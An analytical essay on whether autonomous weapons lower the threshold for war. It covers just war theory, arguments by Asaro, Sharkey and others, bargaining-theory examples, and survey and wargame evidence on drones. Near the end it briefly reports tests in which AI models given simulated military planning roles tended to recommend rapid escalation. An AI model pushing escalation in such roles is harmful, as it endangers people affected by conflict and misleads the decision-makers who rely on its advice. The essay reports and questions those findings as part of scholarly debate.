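# Do autonomous weapons make war too easy? The lowered threshold argument

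## What the argument claims, and what autonomy adds to it

The lowered threshold argument is an objection to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. According to the argument, governments that can fight without sending soldiers will use force more often because they risk fewer casualties and less political opposition. The philosopher Peter Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey each made the argument in 2008, and it has been a standard objection in the international debate ever since.

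An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack, whereas a remotely operated drone is an unmanned aircraft or vehicle whose attacks a person decides at a distance. The American Predators that flew over Iraq and Afghanistan in the 2000s were remotely operated drones, whose crews sat at consoles thousands of miles away and chose when to fire. The Israeli Harpy is a narrow example of an autonomous weapon. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) explains that the Harpy loiters over an area, picks up a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives into the radar if the database does not list it as friendly. The difference matters because nearly all the evidence on whether unmanned weapons make force more frequent comes from drones that people fly.

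Philosophers usually discuss the argument within just war theory, the tradition that sets moral conditions for going to war (*jus ad bellum*) and for conduct in war (*jus in bello*). Jus in bello covers matters such as whom soldiers may attack and how much harm to civilians an attack may risk. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) lists four jus ad bellum conditions: just cause, legitimate authority, proportionality and last resort. Ad bellum proportionality requires that the expected good of a war justify its expected harm to all sides. Last resort requires that a government choose war only when no reasonable alternative remains. Complaints about weapons normally belong to jus in bello; people object to landmines, for example, because they kill civilians. The lowered threshold argument is unusual because it concerns the wars a government would start if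 it had the weapon, so it could count against even a weapon that never hit the wrong target.

Autonomous weapons bear on the decision to go to war through casualty aversion, the tendency of public support for a war to fall as a country's own soldiers die or seem likely to die. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, gives the usual view that US presidents have held back from force partly because the public reacts badly to battlefield deaths, except where people think national survival is at stake (FPRI 2019). Surveys can measure how strong this tendency is.

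### Selling a war and counting the coffins

Asaro's 2008 paper, "How Just Could a Robot War Be?", asks how robots fit into Michael Walzer's version of just war theory. The passage on starting wars, which Blanchard and Taddeo quote at length, is about how leaders win public support. Leaders who have decided on war use propaganda to promote it, whether or not their motives are just. This matters more in a democracy, where citizens may disagree about whether the war is worth fighting and a leader who defies them suffers politically. An estimate of how many citizens will die is central to the propaganda, and Asaro adds that this holds even when the only citizens at risk are volunteer soldiers. Politicians have adapted by keeping to relatively safe ways of fighting and investing in technology that promises to lower the risk further. Robot soldiers would push the estimate towards zero. This raises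 the fear, which Asaro ranks among the strongest moral aversions to such machines, that a leader who has them will find it easier to go to war against the public's wishes.

Asaro is reporting a fear here and describing a mechanism that would make it reasonable, without giving a count of wars. His overall verdict was also milder than the passage might suggest. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, he concluded that robot soldiers are neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable under Walzer's theory.

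Sharkey makes the argument more bluntly in *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom* (2008). At the time, the US military had more than 4,000 ground robots in Iraq, most of them for bomb disposal, and there was some prospect of unmanned systems that would make lethal decisions for themselves. Sharkey argued that the "body-bag count" is one of the great inhibitors of military action, and that fewer body bags mean fewer disincentives to start wars. Blanchard and Taddeo note that this count refers to a country's own soldiers. The deaths of enemy soldiers and foreign civilians carry much less political weight.

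Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy* (2012) makes the same point using the Dover test, an American term named after the Delaware air base where the military brings back its dead in flag-draped coffins. The test is how much the number of dead hurts an administration's chances at the next election. Sharkey expects citizens to care much less about action abroad without the coffins, apart from its financial cost, and he thinks the military could then find it easier to start and run wars. Asaro is concerned with an estimate that leaders make before a war, but coffins arrive during one, so their absence would also make a war easier to continue. Sharkey hedges all of this with "could", and he ends the chapter by admitting that nobody knows whether autonomous robots will reduce public pressure to prevent wars. Most of his case against the weapons rests on their inability to tell civilians from combatants.

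More recently, some machine-learning researchers have taken up the argument. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) assume that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than human armies do. They call this assumption optimistic, but argue that even if it holds, the weapons will make war easier to start. A strong state that invades a weak one with machines will face less opposition at home, because fewer of its own people die. Low-intensity clashes between equally matched states will also become easier to start, and any of them may escalate. Better engineering does not solve the problem, because the more capably machines replace soldiers, the less leaders risk by going to war. The researchers mainly recommend that states not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence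 on the battlefield. The paper is a position piece, and it supports the claim that wars will become more frequent mostly with historical evidence that dominance in a new military technology has not always brought stability.

Diplomats have also taken up the argument. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution that lists "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" among its concerns, along with an arms race and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, gives the vote as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly passed the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Binding rules have less support. Halfway through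 a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states favoured them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference works by consensus, and it closed on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The votes are good evidence that governments think the worry deserves to be taken seriously, but not that it is correct.

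### The five premises

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Autonomous weapons reduce casualties on the side that uses them.
2. The prospect of such casualties restrains leaders from using force.
3. When that restraint weakens, no other restraint takes its place.
4. Leaders therefore use force more often.
5. This is bad overall.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical. Premise 5 is a moral judgement, though it depends partly on facts about what the extra wars would be like. Strictly, premise 4 is a conclusion drawn from the first three. It is listed separately because someone could check it directly, by counting, and because it might be false even if the first three were true. An adversary who sees that force has become easier for the other side to use may give in before anyone shoots, a possibility studied in bargaining theory.

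Premise 1 is mostly sound, but an enemy who cannot kill soldiers may attack other people instead. Both Sharkey and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker opponents to respond with terrorism, which would shift some of the risk from troops abroad to civilians at home. Premise 2 is subject to FPRI's exception for wars of survival. It also seems to require a leader who has to persuade voters, because Asaro's mechanism depends on this and has little bearing on a ruler who doesn't have to persuade anyone.

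Asaro and Sharkey both give premise 3 the least attention, but the argument fails without it. Even if casualties stopped mattering, other restraints on war would remain. Sharkey makes an exception for the expense to the taxpayer, and FPRI mentions foreign opposition, which open acts of war tend to provoke. Terrorist retaliation would also be a restraint, and Sharkey expects other countries to acquire the same machines, so that a state's freedom from risk "could be short lived". Premise 3 can be true even if these restraints persist, as long as they do not grow enough to make up for the loss of concern about casualties. Whether they would is an empirical question, but the answer is more or less taken for granted in the 2008 statements.

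On premise 5, Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that saving lives in each war is no gain if wars become frequent enough. Total deaths are the number of wars multiplied by the average deaths per war. If autonomous weapons cut deaths per war by 40 per cent, to take an invented figure, total deaths would still rise if wars became more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as frequent. But the moral question does not depend only on total deaths. Casualty aversion discourages governments from sending troops to stop massacres as well as from launching foolish invasions. If enough of the extra wars were rescues, premise 5 would be false even if premises 1 to 4 were all true.

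### Bombers, cruise missiles and body armour

None of the five premises depends on autonomy. The argument would apply equally well if premise 1 were about remotely operated drones, cruise missiles, or bombers that fly above the reach of anti-aircraft guns. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the point to body armour and medics, which also keep soldiers alive and so, by the same logic, make it easier to win support for war. The essay, written from a soldier's perspective, calls the reasoning "a little bit gross" because it asks ordinary soldiers to die for the sake of manipulating the political system.

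The distaste is understandable, but it doesn't count against premises 1 to 4. If soldiers' deaths restrain governments, they do so whether or not anyone likes the fact. The complaint has more force against remedies, especially any rule that keeps soldiers on the battlefield so that the risk to them deters war. Better armour lowers the expected deaths somewhat, but a leader must still win support for the war. Making war easier to start can count against a technology without settling whether to use it. It counts very little against body armour, and the lives saved count for a lot. So the objection refutes only someone who thinks that any technology that reduces casualties is wrong for that reason. Sharkey does not think this. He says commanders have a moral responsibility to protect their soldiers, and he praises the use of robots against roadside bombs.

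Drones and bombers are harder to dismiss, because they greatly reduce the risk to a state's own forces. Asaro accepts that the argument extends to them. In a 2010 interview, *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, he said that one can question the morality of military robots without treating autonomy as a qualitative leap, and his main example was American drone strikes in Pakistan. The 2008 passage also describes the search for safe ways of fighting as a strategy that politicians already had. On this view, the argument should apply to drones and bombers too. That is consistent, but awkward for anyone who wants to use it to justify a ban on autonomous weapons, since a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave bombers, missiles and drones in place.

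Sharkey tries to distinguish robots from missiles. A cruise missile can correct its own course, but its only purpose is to destroy a target. A robot can carry several weapons into a war zone without anyone deciding in advance what it will do there, so it can stand in for a soldier. This distinction seems right, since no government can patrol a city with cruise missiles. But a remotely controlled robot can also stand in for a soldier, so the distinction puts drones in the same group as autonomous weapons.

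### What autonomy removes

A better answer starts from what remote control requires, including people. Sharkey writes that remotely operated systems cost more to make and need many support staff, and that one soldier cannot operate several robots alone. American planners wanted robots as "force multipliers", so that a single soldier could start a large attack from the ground and the air. Sharkey quotes a 2009 US Air Force plan in which one pilot commands a swarm of cooperating aircraft. Asaro described a halfway stage in which one person steers several machines through an interface like a video game's. He thought the resulting overload and mistakes would become an argument for removing the person.

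Remote control also requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam and which barely works under water. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that signal jamming and underwater warfare inherently favour weapons with no human in the loop. They also discuss the Lancet, a Russian munition that loiters before diving on a target and carries an onboard computer for tracking. Ukraine's former commander-in-chief singled it out as particularly difficult to defend against.

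Without these two limits, a government could send far more machines than it can drones, and could send them against opponents whose jamming is good enough to keep drones away. The difference in scale might be very large, because a modest number of crews can carry out an air campaign, but an invasion by remote control would need something like an army of operators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry about an invasion in which the aggressor loses few lives, which drones alone could hardly carry out.

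Autonomy adds only more of the same effect. A leader who sends a drone already risks no pilot, so replacing the drone with an autonomous weapon adds almost nothing to premise 1. Autonomy strengthens the premise when it replaces people whom drones could not have replaced, such as infantry on a front where communications are jammed or the crew of a submarine. Anyone who uses the argument against autonomy in particular has to show that there are many such missions and that fear of casualties is what now keeps governments from ordering them.

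Autonomous weapons might also differ from drones in a way unrelated to casualties, because drones need operators, who can refuse orders or talk to journalists. Asaro warned that robot armies could let smaller groups dominate larger populations with fewer human collaborators, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that fewer people might know of a covert campaign. If leaders are wary of force partly because they need willing subordinates, autonomy weakens a restraint that remote control leaves in place. That would support premise 3, but research on casualty aversion cannot test whether this happens.

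Experience with drones therefore bears directly on whether leaders use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe, because drones already keep those soldiers safe. It is a weaker guide to how much more force autonomous weapons would bring, because the need for crews and radio links has limited what anyone could do with a drone.

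## What theory shows about cheaper wars

The lowered threshold argument treats war like most goods, which people buy more of when the price falls. But a war takes two sides, and both can usually do better by settling. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why, if fighting is costly for everyone, rational governments don't agree beforehand to the outcome a war would produce.

In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or pay $20 each to fight for it with an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, minus the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost A and its opponent a and b respectively, measured as fractions of what is at stake. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever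 A gets a share between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so some peaceful split is better for both sides than war as long as fighting has a cost.

Now suppose robots cut the first player's cost of fighting from $20 to $5. Fighting is now worth $45 to that player, who will refuse anything less, but both players still prefer any split that gives the first between $46 and $69. The lower cost brings the first player better terms without a fight. Ognjen Arandjelović argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons favour peace, and the bargaining account is consistent with that conclusion. But whoever had the weapons would set the terms of that peace, and the other side might not consider it a gain.

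War happens only when something stops the two sides from reaching a deal or keeping it. Fearon considers two obstacles most important. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve (how much it will endure to get its way) and a reason to lie about it. Or a government may be unable to commit to a deal that it will later want to break. Cheaper fighting can make either obstacle more likely to cause war.

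### How a cheaper war can break a bargain

An invented example shows how this works with private information. A and B have to divide 100. By fighting, A can expect a share of 70 if its forces are strong and 50 if they are weak, before counting the cost of the war. The two cases are equally likely, and only A knows which is true. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights. War costs B 10.

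Suppose first that war costs A 15. A strong A will then accept 55 or more, and a weak A will accept 35 or more. B can offer 55, which A accepts in either case, and keep 45. If B offers 35 instead, it keeps 65 if A is weak, but a strong A fights and B ends up with 100 − 70 − 10 = 20. Offering 35 gives B an average of 42.5, so B offers 55 and there is peace. The table compares this with what happens if robots cut A's cost to 4.

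| | War costs A 15 | War costs A 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe offer, which A always accepts | 55 | 66 |
| B keeps, after the safe offer | 45 | 34 |
| Low offer, which only a weak A accepts | 35 | 46 |
| B's average, after the low offer | 42.5 | 37 |
| B's better choice | Safe offer | Low offer |
| Chance of war | 0 | 1 in 2 |

Powell (2006) describes B's problem as a trade-off between risk and return, since a larger offer makes war less likely but leaves B with less. Gambling on a smaller offer saves B 20 if A is weak. If A is strong, B loses the combined cost of the war, because under the safe offer B would have kept everything the two sides saved by not fighting. With even odds, B therefore gambles whenever the two sides' costs add up to less than 20. The robots reduce that total from 25 to 14, which makes the gamble worthwhile for B.

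A small reduction in cost may therefore change nothing. If robots cut A's cost only to 11, the total would be 21 and B would still play safe. It also doesn't matter which side has the robots. If A's cost stayed at 15 and B's fell from 10 to 4, the total would be 19 and B would gamble. Robots that spare A's soldiers but do more damage to B might leave the peace intact. If A's cost fell to 4 while B's rose to 17, the total would again be 21.

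Fearon proves more generally that when a state makes a demand without knowing where in a range the other side's costs lie, there is some risk of war if the demanding state's own costs are low enough. The proof doesn't show how many more wars a given saving would cause.

A strong A could prevent the war by proving its strength, but announcing it would not help, because a weak A would make the same claim. Giving proof can also put a state at a disadvantage. Fearon recounts that in 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it couldn't explain this to Russia without endangering its plan of attack. Autonomous weapons may make such misjudgements more common than drones do. A rival can count aircraft and crews,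 but much of an autonomous weapon's value lies in software, which outsiders cannot easily inspect and its owner has good reason to hide.

Wars can also start when nobody has a secret. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a rival may attack while it still has a chance. In Fearon's model the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one. A state that is about to field a robot army raises p₂, which gives its rivals a reason to strike first. If the declining state has robots of its own, its c is lower, and a smaller shift in power is enough to make it attack.

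So far each state has been a single actor that bears its own costs. Asaro and Sharkey are more worried about leaders who order wars and leave others to bear the costs. Fearon considers this mechanism "very important empirically" but sets it aside. The model can include it if A's cost is defined as the cost to A's leader, minus whatever the leader personally gains from being at war. Suppose the leader gains 15 in popularity and loses 15 through the deaths of soldiers, for a net cost of zero. B's cost of 10 still leaves room for a deal. If robots cut the loss to 4, the leader gains a net 11 by fighting, which is more than the 10 B would give up to avoid a war, so no deal suits both. This case is the closest to what Asaro fears, but it requires a leader who gains a good deal from war, and robots do not create such leaders.

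### Fighting that proves little

Soldiers' deaths also convey information, because a government that keeps fighting despite them shows that it cares about the outcome. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke 2019) applies bargaining theory to remotely piloted machines that replace people in combat. A battle between machines shows whose machines are better but little about resolve, because neither side loses what it values most. Sending machines may even suggest weak resolve, since a government that risks only equipment may not care enough to risk anything else. Gartzke therefore expects states to fight more often and to settle less by fighting, because the loser can rebuild its machines and try again.

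Like Sharkey, Gartzke expects more attacks on civilians. The Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu, which persuaded President Clinton to withdraw. If there are no soldiers to kill, an enemy has to attack leaders, allies or the public to get the same effect. Where both sides have robots, the winner is also tempted to attack civilians, because a government that has lost all its machines can still refuse to give in.

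Gartzke supports these predictions with historical examples, some of which fit better than others. The Allies entered the Second World War hoping that bombers would spare them the casualties of trench warfare, and ended up killing civilians on a huge scale. But they bombed cities largely because their crews could not hit smaller targets. The crews were also in great danger themselves. Mogadishu is better evidence that a few deaths can end a commitment that a country cares little about. Killing a country's civilians at home might not work as well, since the attacks of September 2001 made Americans more willing to fight.

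Cheaper wars would not necessarily be more frequent, either. Gartzke says that the weaker side may concede peacefully when robots make the outcome obvious, and that automation may mainly move conflicts to places where states had not thought force worthwhile before. For example, Gartzke suggests that cheap ground robots could revive military occupation, which the high cost of labour helped to end. That forecast depends heavily on the robots being autonomous, because remote control requires many operators.

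Retaliation against civilians restores some of the cost that robots remove, if leaders foresee it. In the worked example, robots cut A's cost from 15 to 4. If A expected terrorist attacks that cost it another 7, and B knew this, the total would be back up to 21 and B would make the safe offer. Retaliation that leaders do not foresee would not restrain anyone and would make the wars worse.

### Fewer deaths in each war

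Wars might become less cruel even if they became more frequent. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until a target is confirmed. It need not act out of fear or revenge. It could also avoid the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief, which Arkin thinks contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. When he wrote this, his laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation, and he supported a moratorium while research continued.

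Arkin limits this case to wars that happen anyway, writing that it "only applies when human restraint fails once again". Arkin (2015) adds that robots should work alongside soldiers, on narrow missions, and mainly in wars between states. Following that advice would weaken the lowered threshold argument, because leaders would still have to consider soldiers' lives. But a government that owned the robots could ignore the advice. And if having robots affects whether wars happen, one cannot take the number of wars as given.

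More frequent wars could cancel the benefit of less harm per war, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe. If harm per war falls by 30 per cent, total harm returns to its old level once the number of wars rises by about 43 per cent. Suppose the world would otherwise have ten wars with 1,000 deaths each, and robots cut those deaths by 30 per cent, saving 3,000 lives. If each extra war kills 700 people, between four and five of them would cancel the saving. If the extra wars are small clashes of the kind Gartzke expects, with 250 deaths each, it would take twelve.

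But better targeting is unlikely to cut total harm by 30 per cent. Arkin's robots would prevent crimes and mistakes on the battlefield, and people in wars also die of hunger and disease. If only half the deaths came from attacks that robots could conduct better, a 30 per cent cut in those deaths would reduce the total by 15 per cent, and about 18 per cent more wars would cancel that reduction. Where robots turn a peaceful dispute into a war, as in the worked example, better conduct cannot offset the harm, because nobody would have died without the robots. Arkin does not estimate how much harm robots would prevent, and bargaining theory does not give the number of extra wars, so neither side can show whether total harm would rise or fall.

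### What a government owes its soldiers

Some defenders of unmanned weapons focus on who bears the risks of war rather than on totals. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that some autonomous weapons will redistribute those risks fairly. Bradley Strawser, in *Moral Predators* (2010), defends drones with a principle of unnecessary risk. Roughly, anyone who orders another person to do something good must not expose that person to a deadly risk that doesn't help achieve it. If a drone can carry out a justified mission as well as a pilot can, the commander ought to send the drone. Strawser regards drones as a further step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", a phrase that 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes.

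Strawser admits that drones could lower the threshold and make a state more likely to fight an unjust war. But he writes, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Morality of Killing* (2012), that such predictions "cannot be the basis for demanding an intentional violation" of the principle, given how little we can know. This is a good reply to anyone who would send a pilot into danger just to discourage politicians from going to war, because the danger to the pilot is real and immediate, while the benefit depends on a guess about what politicians will do later.

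The blog post objects that Strawser has changed the subject from whether a state will fight more to what it owes the people it sends. It also argues that he assumes the state would undertake the same missions whatever weapons it had. The objection succeeds against part of the argument, because Strawser's duty applies to a commander who has a drone and a justified mission. A government deciding whether to develop a weapon, or to sign a treaty against it, has not yet put anyone in danger, and it can reasonably ask how the weapon will affect later decisions to fight. The appeal to ignorance also weakens as evidence comes in.

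Strawser defended the use of human-controlled aircraft and rejected weapons that would act without human control. The principle could extend to autonomous weapons, but only for jobs that drones cannot do, since drones already keep soldiers safe.

### The wars that ought to happen

Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argued in 2013 that a lower threshold would also make justified rescues easier, citing Rwanda and Kosovo. Outside governments failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, about six months after the American deaths in Mogadishu. NATO intervened in Kosovo in 1999 but bombed from high altitude to protect its own forces. Michael Walzer, whom Blanchard and Taddeo cite, thought this put an unacceptable share of the risk on civilians. With robots, governments might have been willing to enter Rwanda, and NATO might have fought at closer range in Kosovo.

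Both cases are less favourable than they look. Blanchard and Taddeo point out that critics have also faulted the Kosovo war for failing the test of last resort. Low expected casualties may therefore have made governments fight too soon. In Rwanda the killers lived among their victims, and a rescue force would have had to tell them apart on the ground. Drones could have done little of that, and autonomous robots would have needed an ability to tell people apart that Sharkey doubts they will have.

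McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, accepts that remotely controlled weapons are good in the hands of people fighting a just war. But nobody can reserve the weapons for such people. The weapons may make governments more willing to rescue others but may also weaken the deterrence of aggression, so McMahan concludes that there will have to be trade-offs. The balance depends on who gets the weapons and which wars the fear of casualties now prevents.

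McMahan also shares Asaro's worry that weapons that choose their own targets would let a few people wage war without persuading many others to take part. An aggressor has more to gain from this than a rescuer does, because soldiers have less reason to object to a rescue. Autonomy therefore favours bad wars in a way that lower casualties alone would not. Drones have this effect only to the extent that they need fewer people.

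### Blaming the leader and restricting the weapon

Blanchard and Taddeo argue that jus ad bellum is the wrong basis for objecting to autonomous weapons, though they do not deny that the weapons might lead to more wars. They argue that ad bellum proportionality is already hard to judge for a single war, and that judging a weapon by it would mean adding up a series of unforeseeable wars, each of which affects the next. They also accuse both sides of the debate of confusing proportionality with precision, since an accurate weapon can still be used in a war that does more harm than good. Finally, they think autonomous weapons will change the nature of war so much that one cannot compare the number of wars before and after.

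They are right about precision, but the lowered threshold argument does not depend on it. Prediction is hard for everyone who has to decide about the weapons, including those who would permit them. Even if the meaning of "war" changes, one can still compare how many people die from the use of force.

Their reply about last resort is stronger. A war is unjust if leaders start it before trying reasonable alternatives, whatever weapons they have, and the leaders are to blame. But a government deciding which weapons to build or ban also has to consider the likely effects of those weapons. Governments restrict the spread of plutonium even though the attacker would be to blame for a nuclear attack. If a weapon will foreseeably tempt leaders into wars they ought not to fight, the likely deaths in those wars count against the weapon. Blanchard and Taddeo leave room for this, since they say their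 criticisms do not make autonomous weapons acceptable.

Weapons can also affect a leader's judgement of whether war is the last resort. This condition requires a government to judge whether any alternative has a good chance of avoiding war, not to try every conceivable one. Blanchard and Taddeo describe how, by the mid-1990s, people were beginning to envision wars that information technology would make quick and almost free of casualties. A leader who sincerely believed a war would go this way might give up on diplomacy too early and still think the condition had been met.

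## What surveys and wargames found

Researchers have used survey experiments to measure how much more willing people become to use force when their own soldiers are safe. They randomly assign people to read different versions of a story and compare the groups' answers, so any difference in the answers should come from the difference between the stories. Most of the experiments relevant to the lowered threshold argument compare drones with soldiers or piloted aircraft.

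### Drones instead of soldiers

In January 2015 the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke recruited 3,784 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each read a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen and rated the attack on a four-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval. The story had twelve versions, which Walsh and Schulzke describe in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), written for the US Army War College. Depending on the version, the attackers used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and their goal was to kill terrorists, protect oil shipping, stop mass killings or save an allied government from rebels.

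Readers approved of drones more than of ground troops whatever the goal, but the gap was small. Average approval was just below "somewhat approve" for drones and part of the way towards "somewhat disapprove" for ground troops, a difference about as large as that between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip public opinion towards war only where it was already closely divided.

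People on Mechanical Turk are younger and more liberal than Americans in general, so Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, ran a similar experiment on two groups. One was 1,000 adults whom the polling firm YouGov had matched to the US population, and the other was 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk. The target was always al Qaeda bases in Yemen, and readers rated the attack from 1 ("definitely do not carry out") to 7 ("definitely carry out"). After adjustment for party, age and similar traits, the odds of full support were 28 per cent lower for ground troops than for drones in the representative sample, and 35 to 37 per cent lower in the Mechanical Turk sample. Without the adjustment, the reduction in the representative sample was 21 per cent and only marginally significant. If half of the readers fully supported the drone attack, a 28 per cent reduction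 in the odds would mean about 42 per cent fully supported the ground attack.

Neither group significantly preferred drones to piloted aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that Americans think of all air warfare as safe because enemies have shot down so few of their pilots in recent decades. If so, drones have not lowered the threshold much more than piloted aircraft already had. The comparison with ground troops is the relevant one for autonomous weapons that would replace infantry. It is still a loose guide, because the experiment described a single raid and an army of robots could do much more.

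Opinion polls show larger gaps. In June 2014, according to figures that Walsh and Schulzke reproduce, 56 per cent of Americans favoured drone strikes against the Islamic State and 43 per cent favoured strikes by manned aircraft. That September, 71 per cent favoured air strikes in Iraq and 39 per cent favoured sending ground troops. But sending ground troops also suggests a bigger war, so the gap can't all be attributed to concern about casualties.

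The drone version of the news story told readers that no American would be at risk, which may have prompted them to think about casualties. Walsh and Schulzke therefore ran another experiment on a representative sample, in which people chose between pairs of attacks described without mentioning military casualties. Again, they preferred drones to ground troops and saw little difference between drones and piloted aircraft.

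Readers may also infer from a government's choice of drones that ground troops would have been in unusual danger. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three further experiments in which readers learned that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops. Support no longer differed between the two. This suggests that the earlier experiments overstated how much soldiers' safety matters by itself, although there may still be some effect, since one as small as the original is easy to miss. But in real life leaders choose their weapons and voters draw conclusions from the choice, so the earlier design may still be the better guide to how the public would react to an announcement.

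### Goals, civilians and alternatives

The experiment with pairs of attacks also compared the weapon's effect on support with the effects of other factors. Each person judged five pairs of attacks, which differed in the weapon, the target, the goal, the chance of success, the risk to civilians and the reaction abroad. Replacing drones with ground troops reduced support for an attack about as much as changing its goal from fighting terrorism to restraining a hostile state. A high risk to civilians reduced support more. A moderate or high chance of success, compared with a low one, also had a larger effect than the weapon. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) reports a similar experiment on Americans, in which expected civilian casualties influenced support more than the weapon's type or effectiveness did.

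The results for humanitarian intervention are mixed. When people chose between pairs of attacks, they favoured stopping genocide at least as much as fighting terrorism, but when they read news stories, humanitarian intervention was the least popular of the four goals. It was also the only goal for which readers of the 2015 stories preferred piloted aircraft to drones. That preference counts against Beauchamp and Savulescu's case for easier humanitarian intervention, though drones still had more support than ground troops.

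Concern for foreign civilians might partly replace the lost concern about soldiers, contrary to premise 3. Walsh and Schulzke told some people to expect few civilian deaths from a strike and others to expect more, then told everyone the same outcome. Those who had expected few deaths felt more regret and less satisfaction. The effect was weaker when the precise weapons came from piloted aircraft. People apparently hold drones to a higher standard because they expect drones to be precise, and they might hold an autonomous weapon to an even higher one if its makers advertised it as more accurate. But this restraint works only if the public hears about the deaths, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect journalists to find it harder to report them when fewer people are on the battlefield.

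Another experiment comes close to testing the condition of last resort. Walsh and Schulzke asked 1,241 people from Mechanical Turk about an attack on insurgents who were threatening a bridge in Iraq. Some read that the alternatives to an American attack were likely to work, and others that they were unlikely to. Good alternatives reduced the odds of stronger support by about 49 per cent for drones, 37 per cent for piloted aircraft and 55 per cent for ground troops. The differences between these figures are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment did not show that good alternatives mattered less to people who read about drones, as they should have if drones made people careless about war.

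This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes the public will keep treating force as a last resort, but it doesn't show that people preferred diplomacy. The alternatives in the story were to drop weapons to the Iraqi soldiers at the bridge or to fly in more Iraqi soldiers, so people who preferred these were choosing to let somebody else fight. When the alternatives were good, the secretary of defense in the story also called the decision "difficult", and some readers may have been responding to the secretary's doubts.

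### Weapons that choose their own targets

Drones already keep their crews safe, so researchers who compare them with autonomous weapons have to look for influences other than crew casualties. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how work was divided between human and machine. They measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed a drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians.

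These influences could work against the lowered threshold argument. If people distrust machines that choose whom to kill, sparing soldiers may win a leader less support with autonomous weapons than with drones. Herzog found that people judge weapons partly by category and keep that judgement even when the expected casualties and effectiveness change. People who put autonomous weapons in a forbidden category might object to them even in a war where their own side suffered no losses.

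Researchers disagree about how firm such objections are. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), a report of a survey experiment in several countries, ordinary surveys often find that the public opposes these weapons, while experiments in the United States suggest that support depends on the circumstances. But those experiments have often used terrorists as the targets, which may inflate approval. Research on drones has the same problem, since Americans support almost any kind of attack on al Qaeda.

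Accepting a weapon is also different from wanting to fight. *AI on the Battlefield?*, based on a survey of 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons correlates with favourable views of AI, militarism and American dominance, and with a sense of competition from other countries. So the people most willing to use the weapons may be those already most willing to use force. This correlation cannot show that the weapons would make anyone else more willing to use force.

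Some writers describe the evidence as stronger than this. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that "studies suggest" countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of human troops. That paragraph cites only the position paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which predicts this effect but does not measure any government's willingness to fight. Grey and Segerie also describe tests in which AI models, put in charge of military planning in simulated conflicts, tended to recommend rapid escalation. This is a reason to be careful about taking military advice from such models, but it isn't evidence about whether human leaders start more wars when their soldiers are safe.

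### Losing a machine

Voters do not order attacks, and the officials who do may react differently. Researchers can study officials through wargames, in which players act as decision-makers in an imagined crisis. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play nearly identical games in which an adversary shot down either a drone or an aircraft with people on board. Players who lost a drone escalated less, Lin-Greenberg writes in War on the Rocks. Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment to check the result. The main weakness, shared by most wargames, is that even a large exercise yields few independent results, because players who discuss a crisis together produce one joint decision.

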